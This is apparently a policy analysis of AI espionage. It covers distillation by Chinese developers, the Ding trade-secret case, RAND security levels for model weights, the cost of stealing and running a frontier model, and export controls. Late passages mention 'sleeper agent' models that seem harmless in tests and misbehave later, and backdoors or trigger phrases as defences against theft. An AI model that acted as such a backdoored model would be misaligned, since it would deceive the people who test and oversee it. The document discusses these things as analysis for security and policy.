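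In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found a former Google engineer guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but kept the others. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew his conduct would benefit a foreign government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

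The judge found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended this while he was copying the files. Some of the most direct evidence that he wanted to help the Chinese state dated from months after he had copied them. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard.

On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing against the decision on espionage. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

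In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a start-up investor called MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Either way, the case involves private investors and a founder looking for money. The main link to the state is the government talent programme, which recruited people in general rather than asking for these files.

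Zhisuan developed software to help train AI models, but public accounts of the case do not describe a working copy of Google's supercomputer. Building one would also have required chips, which are hard for Chinese companies to obtain. Ding's theft is therefore good evidence that an insider can take valuable designs, but it provides almost no evidence that those designs strengthened China.

Engineers have allegedly taken AI secrets to American rivals too. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, claiming he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before taking a job at OpenAI. Both companies are in California, so commercial rivalry can explain a theft of AI secrets without a contest between states.

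### Model weights

None of these accusations involves a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Anthropic and the three agencies described the collection of answers, and the jury convicted Ding of taking designs for chips, data centres and the software that runs them. A state with the weights of the latest Claude could run it directly and would have less need to collect the model's answers. The developers named in the advisory evidently did not have the weights of every model they distilled, but another organisation in China might have weights it does not share with them.

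As with other kinds of espionage, a lack of public cases is weak evidence that nothing has been stolen, especially since copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may not notice. A government that detected such a theft might also keep quiet to protect its sources.

Two earlier incidents show that weights and secrets can leak without a state's involvement. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. The same year a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and that the company believed he was a private individual.

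### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap is the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. SCSP estimated some of the scores below by eye from Epoch's chart, so those are approximate.

| Date of the figure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Best American and best Chinese model | About 26 points |
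| January 2025 | The same, after the release of DeepSeek R1 | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | The same | About 9 points |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5 points |
| January 2026 | Chinese models and the American frontier, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight model and best model of any kind, average | 3 months |

Dividing the gap in points by the rate of American progress gives a rough lag in time. The best American score was about 142 in January 2025, and Fable 5 reached 163 in June 2026, so American models gained about 21 points in 17 months, or about 15 a year. At that rate, the lag was two or three months in January 2025, about seven that November, and about four in mid-2026.

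The lag averages seven months, a figure Just Security also cites, but Epoch's estimates range from 4 to 14 months. Epoch used actual release dates, so its results differ somewhat from those of a conversion that assumes steady progress.

Epoch's figure for open-weight models is lower because it covers models from every country, including those from Meta, an American company that published some of the best open-weight models for much of the period. In November 2024, Epoch had estimated a much larger gap, with open models trailing closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test.

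All these figures compare models that companies have released, so they leave out any stronger models that companies use only internally. They may also make Chinese models look better than they are, because a single score hides differences between tests. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of programming and science than on ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles.

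### How much distillation contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing is evidence against the official's view. By SCSP's figures, the gap shrank from about 26 points to 3 between September 2023 and January 2025. The three agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe. The gap grew again during 2025, when several of the campaigns were under way. But earlier distillation may have gone undetected, and the gap might have grown faster in 2025 without distillation.

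To measure the effect directly, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can do this because the Chinese developers keep their models and training data private, and the records of what they collected are scattered among several American companies. Even a researcher with access to all of this would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the training runs. The results might also soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for a rival's model, such as grading their own model's work.

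Comparing test results doesn't show how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. Chinese models do relatively well at programming, which is easy to distil, but programming is also profitable, so a company with few chips might concentrate on it anyway. SCSP also warns that Chinese and American scores can converge for reasons other than distillation, and acknowledges real advances in Chinese engineering.

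CNAS still infers that distillation is valuable, partly because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market put so much effort into it. It also notes that few firms in China sell expert-written training data, which American developers buy in large quantities. Answers from Claude could replace that data. In limited measurements of publicly available distilled models, Epoch found meaningful improvements on particular tests.

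CNAS's argument from volume is weaker. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. CNAS notes that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch thinks DeepSeek used when it trained R1 to imitate good solutions. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, or between 1 and 4 billion tokens, which is below Epoch's estimate for R1. MiniMax took most of the rest, so any large benefit probably went to MiniMax and, to a lesser extent, Moonshot.

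The answers were cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens of output from its mid-priced models. At that price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million to $6 million, and the agencies wrote that the developers paid less by buying subscriptions in bulk. Paying experts to write as much material would cost far more. But the developers still had to pay for their own chips, engineers and pre-training, so they saved on only one part of the cost of building a model.

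Published costs can mislead in the other direction. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 with the more than $100 million OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. The agencies object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek did disclose in its report that the figure covered only the final training run and none of the research before it.

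Distillation cannot account for everything Chinese developers have achieved, because a model's answers do not reveal how it works inside. For example, nobody could have learned multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, by asking Claude questions. While a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, which takes up a lot of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's technique compressed that record by more than 90 per cent compared with its previous model, so the same chips could serve more users. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes Chinese developers as world leaders in this kind of efficiency research.

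DeepSeek also denies that it copied the reasoning that made R1 famous. It told the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper on the model that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It said it had rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some containing text by other AI models. Other researchers soon got similar results with the same method on a small scale, so the method works without a rival's answers, but this does not prove that DeepSeek used none.

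Some Chinese developers think that distillation holds them back. AI Under Heaven reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly did so partly out of fear of the White House's reaction, and partly because copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers had the same problem.

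### Is it balancing?

There is little evidence that the Chinese state directs the distillation of American models. The Soviet VPK listed the technology it wanted, paid for it and distributed it, whereas the American agencies claim only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. According to Reuters, Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Developers have asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers, which they would hardly need to do if the ministry had ordered the collection. Zhang's ban also suggests that a large company is free not to take part.

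The companies' choice of targets fits a commercial motive at least as well as a military one. Business customers pay most for coding and the use of software tools, but these abilities also matter for hacking, so targeting them is weak evidence of either motive. But the agencies also reported that Alibaba collected material on customer service and character creation, and DeepSeek on legal and creative writing, which a government would not target first if it wanted to offset American military power.

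The Chinese military uses some of the resulting models. Just Security cites dozens of contracts in which the armed forces ordered systems built on DeepSeek's models. CNAS says that a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on one such system. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army can use its models without the company's help. American officials claim, however, that DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The Pentagon put Alibaba on a list of companies that it says support the Chinese armed forces. Alibaba denies any such link and has sued to be removed from the list.

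When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, the American armed forces and China's neighbours can use the model too, so publishing is an odd way to balance a dominant power. It makes more sense as a way for a company to win users quickly, although it can also weaken American developers by giving away something close to what they sell.

It is hardest to know what the companies would have done if the United States had not been a threatening power. Figures on developers in friendly countries would help, but CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation excludes those developers, so figures based on that definition cannot show whether French or South Korean companies do the same.

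The rivalry between the two governments seems to matter indirectly, because American restrictions made distillation a more attractive way for the companies to compete for customers in China. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips, caused by American export controls, and a shortage of good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude "just to be fast". Yoo and Lee similarly found that espionage increases under export sanctions.

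## What it would take to steal and run a frontier model

A thief who took a model's weights would have the model itself, whereas distillation gives a developer only the model's answers. A government stealing the weights would avoid most of the difficulties that held back copied aircraft and engines, but it would have to get past the developer's security and then find enough chips to run the copy.

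### Weights compared with blueprints

In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine American AI companies about Chinese espionage. In the letter, which Banks published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they argued that stealing weights is more like taking a finished product than a blueprint. The table compares weights with the drawings of a jet engine.

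| Property | Drawings of a jet engine | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stolen item complete? | Rarely, because material recipes, test results and production steps are usually in other files | Nearly, though the thief also needs the model's architecture |
| Does it work as copied? | No, someone has to build the engine first | Yes, on suitable chips |
| How much tacit knowledge is missing? | Much of what the makers know about materials and machining | Little for running the model, much for building its successor |
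| What must the thief manufacture? | Every engine, and often the tools to make it | Nothing, if the thief can obtain enough chips |
| How visible is the theft? | Foreign observers can eventually study the resulting aircraft | Possibly never visible, because the owner keeps the original and the thief can run the copy in private |

Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to imitate because they are so complex. Complexity protects an object only from people who have to rebuild it, however, and a frontier model can be copied. It has perhaps a trillion weights, which interact in ways its own developers only partly understand, but a computer can duplicate them exactly and confirm with a routine calculation that the copy matches the original.

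The copy also includes the effects of things nobody wrote down. If a model's abilities depend on an unnoticed accident in its training, as the warhead material Fogbank depended on an unnoticed impurity, the weights include the effects of that accident. A model tolerates small errors better than a jet engine does, since developers often round off weights to save memory and lose little performance.

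According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would need only the model's architecture besides the weights and the chips. The architecture is the plan for how the computer uses the weights. It contains much less information than the weights and is harder to keep secret, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

Open-weight models show that outsiders can use weights without help from the people who trained them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, who compared such a model to a helper that people can take home and use as they like. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. When Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, hobbyists were running the model on their own computers within days. However, Meta had published the software for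 running it, and someone who stole a closed model might not have that software.

Running a much larger model also takes more skill, because engineers have to divide it among many chips and keep data moving between them. A thief might need to rewrite software designed for American chips so that the model runs efficiently on Chinese ones. But Chinese developers already run very large models of their own, so they have most of the absorptive capacity they would need. Gilli and Gilli thought conditions favoured theft most when the thief had only a few problems left to solve, as these developers do.

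Developers would find it hard to recognise a stolen copy of their model. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* describes one possible test, in which a developer trains its model to react to a secret phrase and later tries the phrase on a suspect model. This works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model. Banerjee doubts that thieves would profit from offering it to the public, and an intelligence service would have good reason to keep it to itself.

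### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect training methods, uses the same levels and gives the resources assumed for each attacker.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
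|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states in their standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

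RAND put disloyal employees and criminal groups together because defending against either takes a similar investment. An employee has far less money but already has access. RAND is cautious about SL5, saying one could "plausibly" claim that such a system would stop most top-priority operations.

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for balancing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. A government would not have to make a model a national priority to steal it from a developer that has reached only SL3.

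*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic strengthened the protection of its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The best-equipped states are the most likely exceptions to "most attackers".

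Model weights are much safer on a network with no connection to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, mostly to measure how much this slowed the work. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete a broad set of other security improvements by July 2027. But the company thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the weights most worth stealing might exist before those improvements are complete.

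*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, judged the security of frontier developers to be broadly equivalent to SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures but listed several recent lapses at the company. In March a configuration error revealed information about the unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview, and the company later accidentally published the source code of its programming tool. In April unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. There is no public evidence that any of these incidents exposed weights, but they suggest that ordinary mistakes remain common.

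Other accounts also describe security work as unfinished. In *Security*, a talk on protecting weights in data centres, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, though she expected this to become less common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for the highest security level, so developers trying to reach SL5 in 2026 were working towards new requirements.

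The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to leave the building, giving security staff time to notice. But size alone is not much of an obstacle, since the Chinese hackers who entered Pentagon servers reportedly accessed about 50 times as much data.

If the outside assessment is right, a leading state that tried to steal a frontier model in 2026 would have had a good chance of succeeding. Outsiders can't be more definite because they can't fully inspect a developer's defences, and the developer has good reason not to describe them in public.

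### What an intrusion might cost

RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. These figures leave out the cost of much of the research behind the models.

No state has publicly been caught stealing a frontier model's weights, so there is no comparable figure for the cost of an intrusion. The budgets in the table of security levels are the nearest substitute. Training Gemini Ultra cost 20 times as much as a $10 million operation, and training a $1 billion model would cost 100 times as much. But a top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion. If a developer had reached SL4 and a thief needed an operation of that size, stealing a $1 billion model might cost as much as training it.

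These ratios are weak evidence because RAND's budgets are ceilings that define types of attacker, not estimates of what it would cost to steal a particular model. The budgets also exclude most of the attacker's tools. Ten million dollars shared among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay skilled staff, so the state must have bought or developed those tools beforehand.

RAND warned that estimates of what an attack costs can be misleading. An analyst might use the price of a new way to break into a web browser, say $500,000. A state that already has one and uses it against many targets pays much less for each additional attack, but the whole organisation behind the attacks costs much more. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $10 million operation would take up only 1 to 3 per cent of that budget, but it could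 not take place without the rest.

The cost of stealing a model includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt cost $10 million and one in ten succeeded, a state would spend $100 million on average for each stolen model, still far less than a $1 billion training run. The owner's government might also retaliate with sanctions or tighter export controls, which could cost the thief's country much more than the operation.

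AI may be making intrusions easier. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation that attackers can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so faster discovery does not necessarily favour the thief. But a company that repairs its systems slowly is in much more danger than before.

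Stealing a model protected at SL3 would probably cost a small fraction of what it cost to train. This supports the claim that theft is cheaper than invention more clearly than the C-17 case does. China still had to develop and build an aircraft after that theft, whereas the main expense after stealing a model is running it.

### Inference compute and the number of copies

To produce each token, a computer running a model has to read many weights from memory. A frontier model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each running copy occupies a group of chips. The number of copies a country can run therefore depends on how many advanced chips it has.

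Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so the file is one terabyte. This is on the small side, since RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes. The H100, the chip that Nvidia was selling to most AI developers in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the example assumes two servers, or 16 H100s, per copy. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on.

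In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, estimated that Huawei had illicitly obtained enough chip parts from TSMC to give China the computing power of about 1 million H100s. China also had chips from other sources, so its total was higher. At 16 chips per copy, 1 million H100s could run 62,500 copies of a frontier model.

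Estimates of the American lead vary widely. The table shows how many copies the United States could run under each estimate, compared with China's 62,500.

| Estimate | American and Chinese computing power | American copies |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve analysis, October 2025, cited by Just Security | 74% and 14% of the world's high-end total | About 330,000 |
| Chart in Heim's article, spring 2025 | 77% and 12% | About 400,000 |
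| Text of Heim's article | Roughly 10 to 1 | 625,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Roughly 16 to 1 | 1 million |

The first of these estimates appears in Just Security and the last in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. They may differ because the American lead grew between 2025 and late 2026, or because they count different chips. Heim's article itself gives two ratios, one of which, 77 to 12, is only about 6 to 1. A larger model would reduce the number of copies each country could run but leave the ratio unchanged.

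A copy can also work on many tasks at once, because the chips can read each weight from memory once and use it for several users' requests. If each copy handled 50 tasks at a time, a number chosen for illustration, China's 62,500 copies would handle about 3.1 million. No country would use all its chips for one model, since companies need them for other models and for research, but even a twentieth of that capacity would handle more than 150,000 tasks at once.

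Running a stolen model on a small scale is cheap. In 2024 RAND put the cost at under $5 per million tokens. Running it for a whole economy would be far more expensive. At roughly $30,000 per H100, the chips for one copy cost about $480,000, and the chips for 10,000 copies would cost $4.8 billion. A thief that wanted to run the model at that scale would save the cost of training but would have to spend several times that amount on chips, assuming it could buy them at all.

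### Export controls and China's supply of chips

The United States has tried to limit that supply. The first Trump administration began working to keep EUV machines out of China in 2018, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The aim resembles CoCom's, but these controls should be easier to enforce because a few companies control much of the supply of AI chips and the machines that make them.

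The controls have had repeated gaps. The 2022 rules let Nvidia make slightly modified chips for China, including the H800, which DeepSeek used. According to RAND, some restricted Chinese companies built physical bridges to neighbouring facilities where they could use advanced chip-making equipment. In July 2024 industry leaked a planned restriction on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The restriction did not take effect until December, and by then Chinese firms had stockpiled enough memory for several years.

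In the largest leak, Huawei used an intermediary to have TSMC make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip. Smuggling of finished chips was much smaller, with even the highest estimates typically in the tens of thousands. In February 2026 a senior American official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's fastest chips, according to Just Security. Smuggling on this scale could still matter for a stolen model, because a government with 50,000 chips equal to the H100 could run about 3,100 copies, enough for a large intelligence or weapons programme though not for a national economy.

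Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. They have used American chips through foreign cloud services and carried training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. A government would probably hesitate to put stolen American weights in a foreign data centre, where the operator or another intelligence service might find them. But if companies moved their ordinary work abroad, they would free chips at home for the stolen model.

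The United States loosened its export controls in 2026. In January the Trump administration began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it well suited to running models. How much this helps China depends on how many licences American officials grant and how many chips the Chinese government lets companies buy. The administration also suspended, until November 2026, a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones. Without that rule, a restricted company can set up a subsidiary and buy through it, and Just Security notes that some have done so within weeks.

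China's own chip production is growing from a low level. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Heim thought it might take 300,000 of these to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, so Huawei's planned output would equal about 200,000 B200s. By Heim's figures, each 910C, which contains two dies, is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100. A year's planned output would therefore run about 25,000 more copies of the model in the example. Huawei's chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work, and its software is less developed. Chinese chip factories still depend on foreign machines, so production could fall short of the plan.

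### Would computing power decide the contest?

Heim argued in his RAND article that America's lasting advantage comes more from its total computing power than from the quality of its best model. Developers spend only part of their computing power on training frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can concentrate on a few projects and still produce a competitive model. He compared such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make one excellent product but cannot make it in volume or experiment much with new ones. He wrote that with ten times the computing power, the United States could put about ten times as many AI "employees" to work in research, industry and logistics.

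Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. That forecast seems to have been too favourable to China, since 80,000 Hours still put Chinese models about six months behind in late 2026. The size of the lag does not affect his main argument. If he is right, stolen weights would give China something it can nearly make for itself, but it would still lack the chips it needs to use AI widely.

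Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion from the opposite direction. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he argued that if AI advances quickly, developers will not improve their security in time. He distinguished three stages:

- When models make AI research labour ten times faster, he expects security of perhaps SL3 or lower. A state could steal such a model easily, but might not yet consider it a top priority.
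- When models outperform the best human experts, he expects security of perhaps SL4 or lower. More governments would understand what was at stake, and one of them would probably steal the model.
- When models are far beyond human ability, he expects security to be good enough to prevent theft, partly because earlier models will have helped to improve it. He is less sure of this stage, because states might also make unprecedented efforts.

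Rivals would then have much the same early models. They would differ mainly in how many chips they had, how quickly they adapted to a stolen model and how well they used it. Greenblatt considers chips the most important of these, because the models themselves could speed up the other two. He concludes that export controls have to cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them. The assessment that developers were at about SL3 in 2026 supports his view of their security but does not show that a state will steal their models.

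Greenblatt also expects the United States would steal Chinese models if China took the lead and kept its weights private. If so, theft would depend on which country had the better model, regardless of which was the stronger power overall. The American seizure of German aerospace technology in the 1940s fits this pattern.

A lead in computing power can matter even when both sides have the same weights. Models often solve harder problems when they have more time to reason or can make many attempts, so the country with more chips could get better results from the same model. A lead of five or ten to one would be very valuable for work that benefits steadily from running more copies, such as serving millions of businesses.

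A severe shortage of chips would matter less for work that needs only a limited number of copies of the model. If 3,000 copies can find most of the exploitable flaws in a rival's networks, another 30,000 may add little. A state that wanted to offset a stronger power's military advantage might give such work priority and accept that its economy would use AI less. It could then gain a good deal of power from stolen weights despite the shortage.

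A country also needs weapons, not just chips, to turn AI into military strength. A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked who would win a war between two countries with the same AI if one had ten times the computing power but only a fifth as many drones. Greenblatt's argument does not settle this, because Greenblatt compares the countries' ability to use AI and says little about the weapons that AI would control. China makes far more small drones than the United States, so it might get more military use out of AI than its share of the world's chips suggests.

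## How long a stolen model would keep the gap closed

A stolen frontier model starts to go out of date at once, because its developer keeps training better ones. In the model of lag set out earlier, the benefit of one theft lasts for L − d, where L is the follower's own lag and d is the time it needs to put the stolen model to use.

### How many months one theft buys

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and by about four in mid-2026. Any figure for how long a thief would need to put stolen weights to use is an assumption, but one or two months would give engineers who already run very large models time to adapt their software and test the result.

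| Stolen item | Follower's own lag | Time to put it to use | Benefit of one theft | Theft needed to keep the lag at half or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 7 months | 1 month | 6 months | Every 2.5 months |
| AI model | 7 months | 2 months | 5 months | Every 1.5 months |
| AI model | 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | Every month |
| AI model | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | Not possible |
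| Fighter aircraft (earlier example) | 15 years | 8 years | 7 years | Not possible |

In the most favourable case, the lag falls from seven months to one when the thief starts running the model, then climbs back to seven over the next six months. To avoid falling all the way back, the thief would need to steal a new model every two to six months, depending on the row. Over ten years that means 20 to 60 successful thefts, compared with only one or two for the fighter programme.

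However, stealing an AI model can close a much larger share of the lag than stealing fighter plans. A stolen model can remove six months of a seven-month lag, while stolen fighter plans remove less than half of a 15-year lag, no matter how often the follower steals. This is mainly because a country has to build aircraft before it can use them.

Frequent theft is risky and may not stay cheap. Stealing a model every 2.5 months would take about five thefts a year. If each had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed, the chance of all five doing so would be only 33 per cent. At the earlier illustrative cost of $100 million per stolen model, including failed attempts, five would cost $500 million. An intruder who stayed hidden in a developer's network could copy each new model for much less. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggested that attackers might get only one chance because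 developers would tighten security after a theft, but said he would not be surprised if they got many, since security is hard.

Developers can also make a stolen model slower to use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that companies announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that their weights contain backdoors, hidden triggers that would expose a thief to attack. The threat is believable because researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless in tests and misbehave later, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out. A cautious thief would test the model at length before trusting it with military work. If the thief's own lag was four months, two extra months of testing would cut the benefit of the theft from three months to one. The CIA's doctored technology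 created the same problem for the KGB in the 1980s.

These figures measure the age of the thief's best model, which only partly determines its value. A stolen model that can write good software can still do so a year later. Age matters most when the model competes directly with a newer one, for instance when one side uses AI to attack a network and the other uses AI to defend it.

### Running a model without knowing how to build the next one

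In the lag model, a follower closes the gap permanently only if it learns to make faster progress itself. Stolen weights don't help much with that. Banerjee wrote that weights reveal the model's architecture "but not much else", so a thief would learn little about AI research from them alone.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring a country's AI power partly by how many generations of frontier models it has, as analysts do with combat aircraft. They note that a country that buys aircraft it cannot design will always depend on a foreign partner. A country that relied on stolen models would likewise depend on a foreign company, which would be trying to stop the theft.

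Banerjee allowed for one exception. If a company had trained a model on its own internal documents, the thief might get the company's research secrets by asking the model for them. A commenter on his post doubted that frontier models had seen such material, but thought the weights might reveal something about the training data.

Banerjee thought that anyone able to steal a model's weights had probably taken many of the developer's research secrets too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could still eliminate a substantial part of a leader's advantage.

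A stolen training method takes longer to produce results than stolen weights do. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer that instantly knew how to reproduce a rival's innovations would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The first model made this way would therefore help for at most four months if the thief would otherwise have caught up in seven, and for at most one month if it would have caught up in four. But the thief could also apply what it had learned to every later model. Stealing both the weights and the method would be most useful, because the thief could use the stolen model while it trained a successor.

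The thief could also distil the stolen model, which means training other models on its answers. Distilling a rival's model through fraudulent accounts is slow and risky, because the rival can close the accounts and hide the model's reasoning. A thief with the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed and see all the reasoning behind them. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. It thinks distillation can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy.

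The Cipher Brief argues that China could distil stolen models into smaller and cheaper ones, and so get round American controls on chips. DeepSeek's own experiments show how far this might work. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The table compares it with two of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it:

| Model | Weights used for each token | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
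|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled version with 32 billion weights | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest distilled version | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The version with 32 billion weights kept most of R1's ability and needs far less memory. The smallest version was still fairly good at mathematics, but it scored 33.8 per cent on the science test, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A thief could therefore run many small copies for narrow tasks but would still need the full model, and the chips to run it, for work that requires broad knowledge.

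### Catching up without stealing weights

If a follower can learn quickly by legal means, its lag will be short and each stolen model will be worth little. Epoch AI gives two examples of such learning. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the models that reason step by step before answering, several developers produced their own within months, sometimes with much less computing power. Followers can learn this quickly because researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and because a company that knows something is possible will put more effort into doing it.

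Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Both Chinese companies still use more of their computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy what leading developers have found. Leading developers also learn from followers, especially when the followers publish their models. When distillation is included, Epoch AI guesses that companies with few chips can make up much of a tenfold gap but probably not all of it.

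The measured lag has nevertheless stayed at several months. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to the overall gap in computing power, which has not changed much either. It thinks the lag is unlikely to shrink over the next two or three years and could grow as American companies build much larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap may be widening.

A longer lag would make stolen weights more valuable. If China's own lag grew from 7 months to 18, a stolen model that took one month to put to use would help for 17 months instead of 6. So if American export controls slow Chinese developers, they will also increase the reward for stealing a model. Yoo and Lee found that espionage rises under export sanctions, which suggests that governments respond to such incentives. But the controls would also limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run.

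### A stolen model that does research

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them. The Cipher Brief considers these unreleased models the main danger, partly because companies may use them to automate AI research. It adds that Chinese hackers could know more about the models than American officials do.

Stealing a model before its release also gives the thief a head start on the public. If a developer finished a model three months before releasing it, a thief that took it immediately and needed one month to put it to use could use it two months before any customer, though still after the developer.

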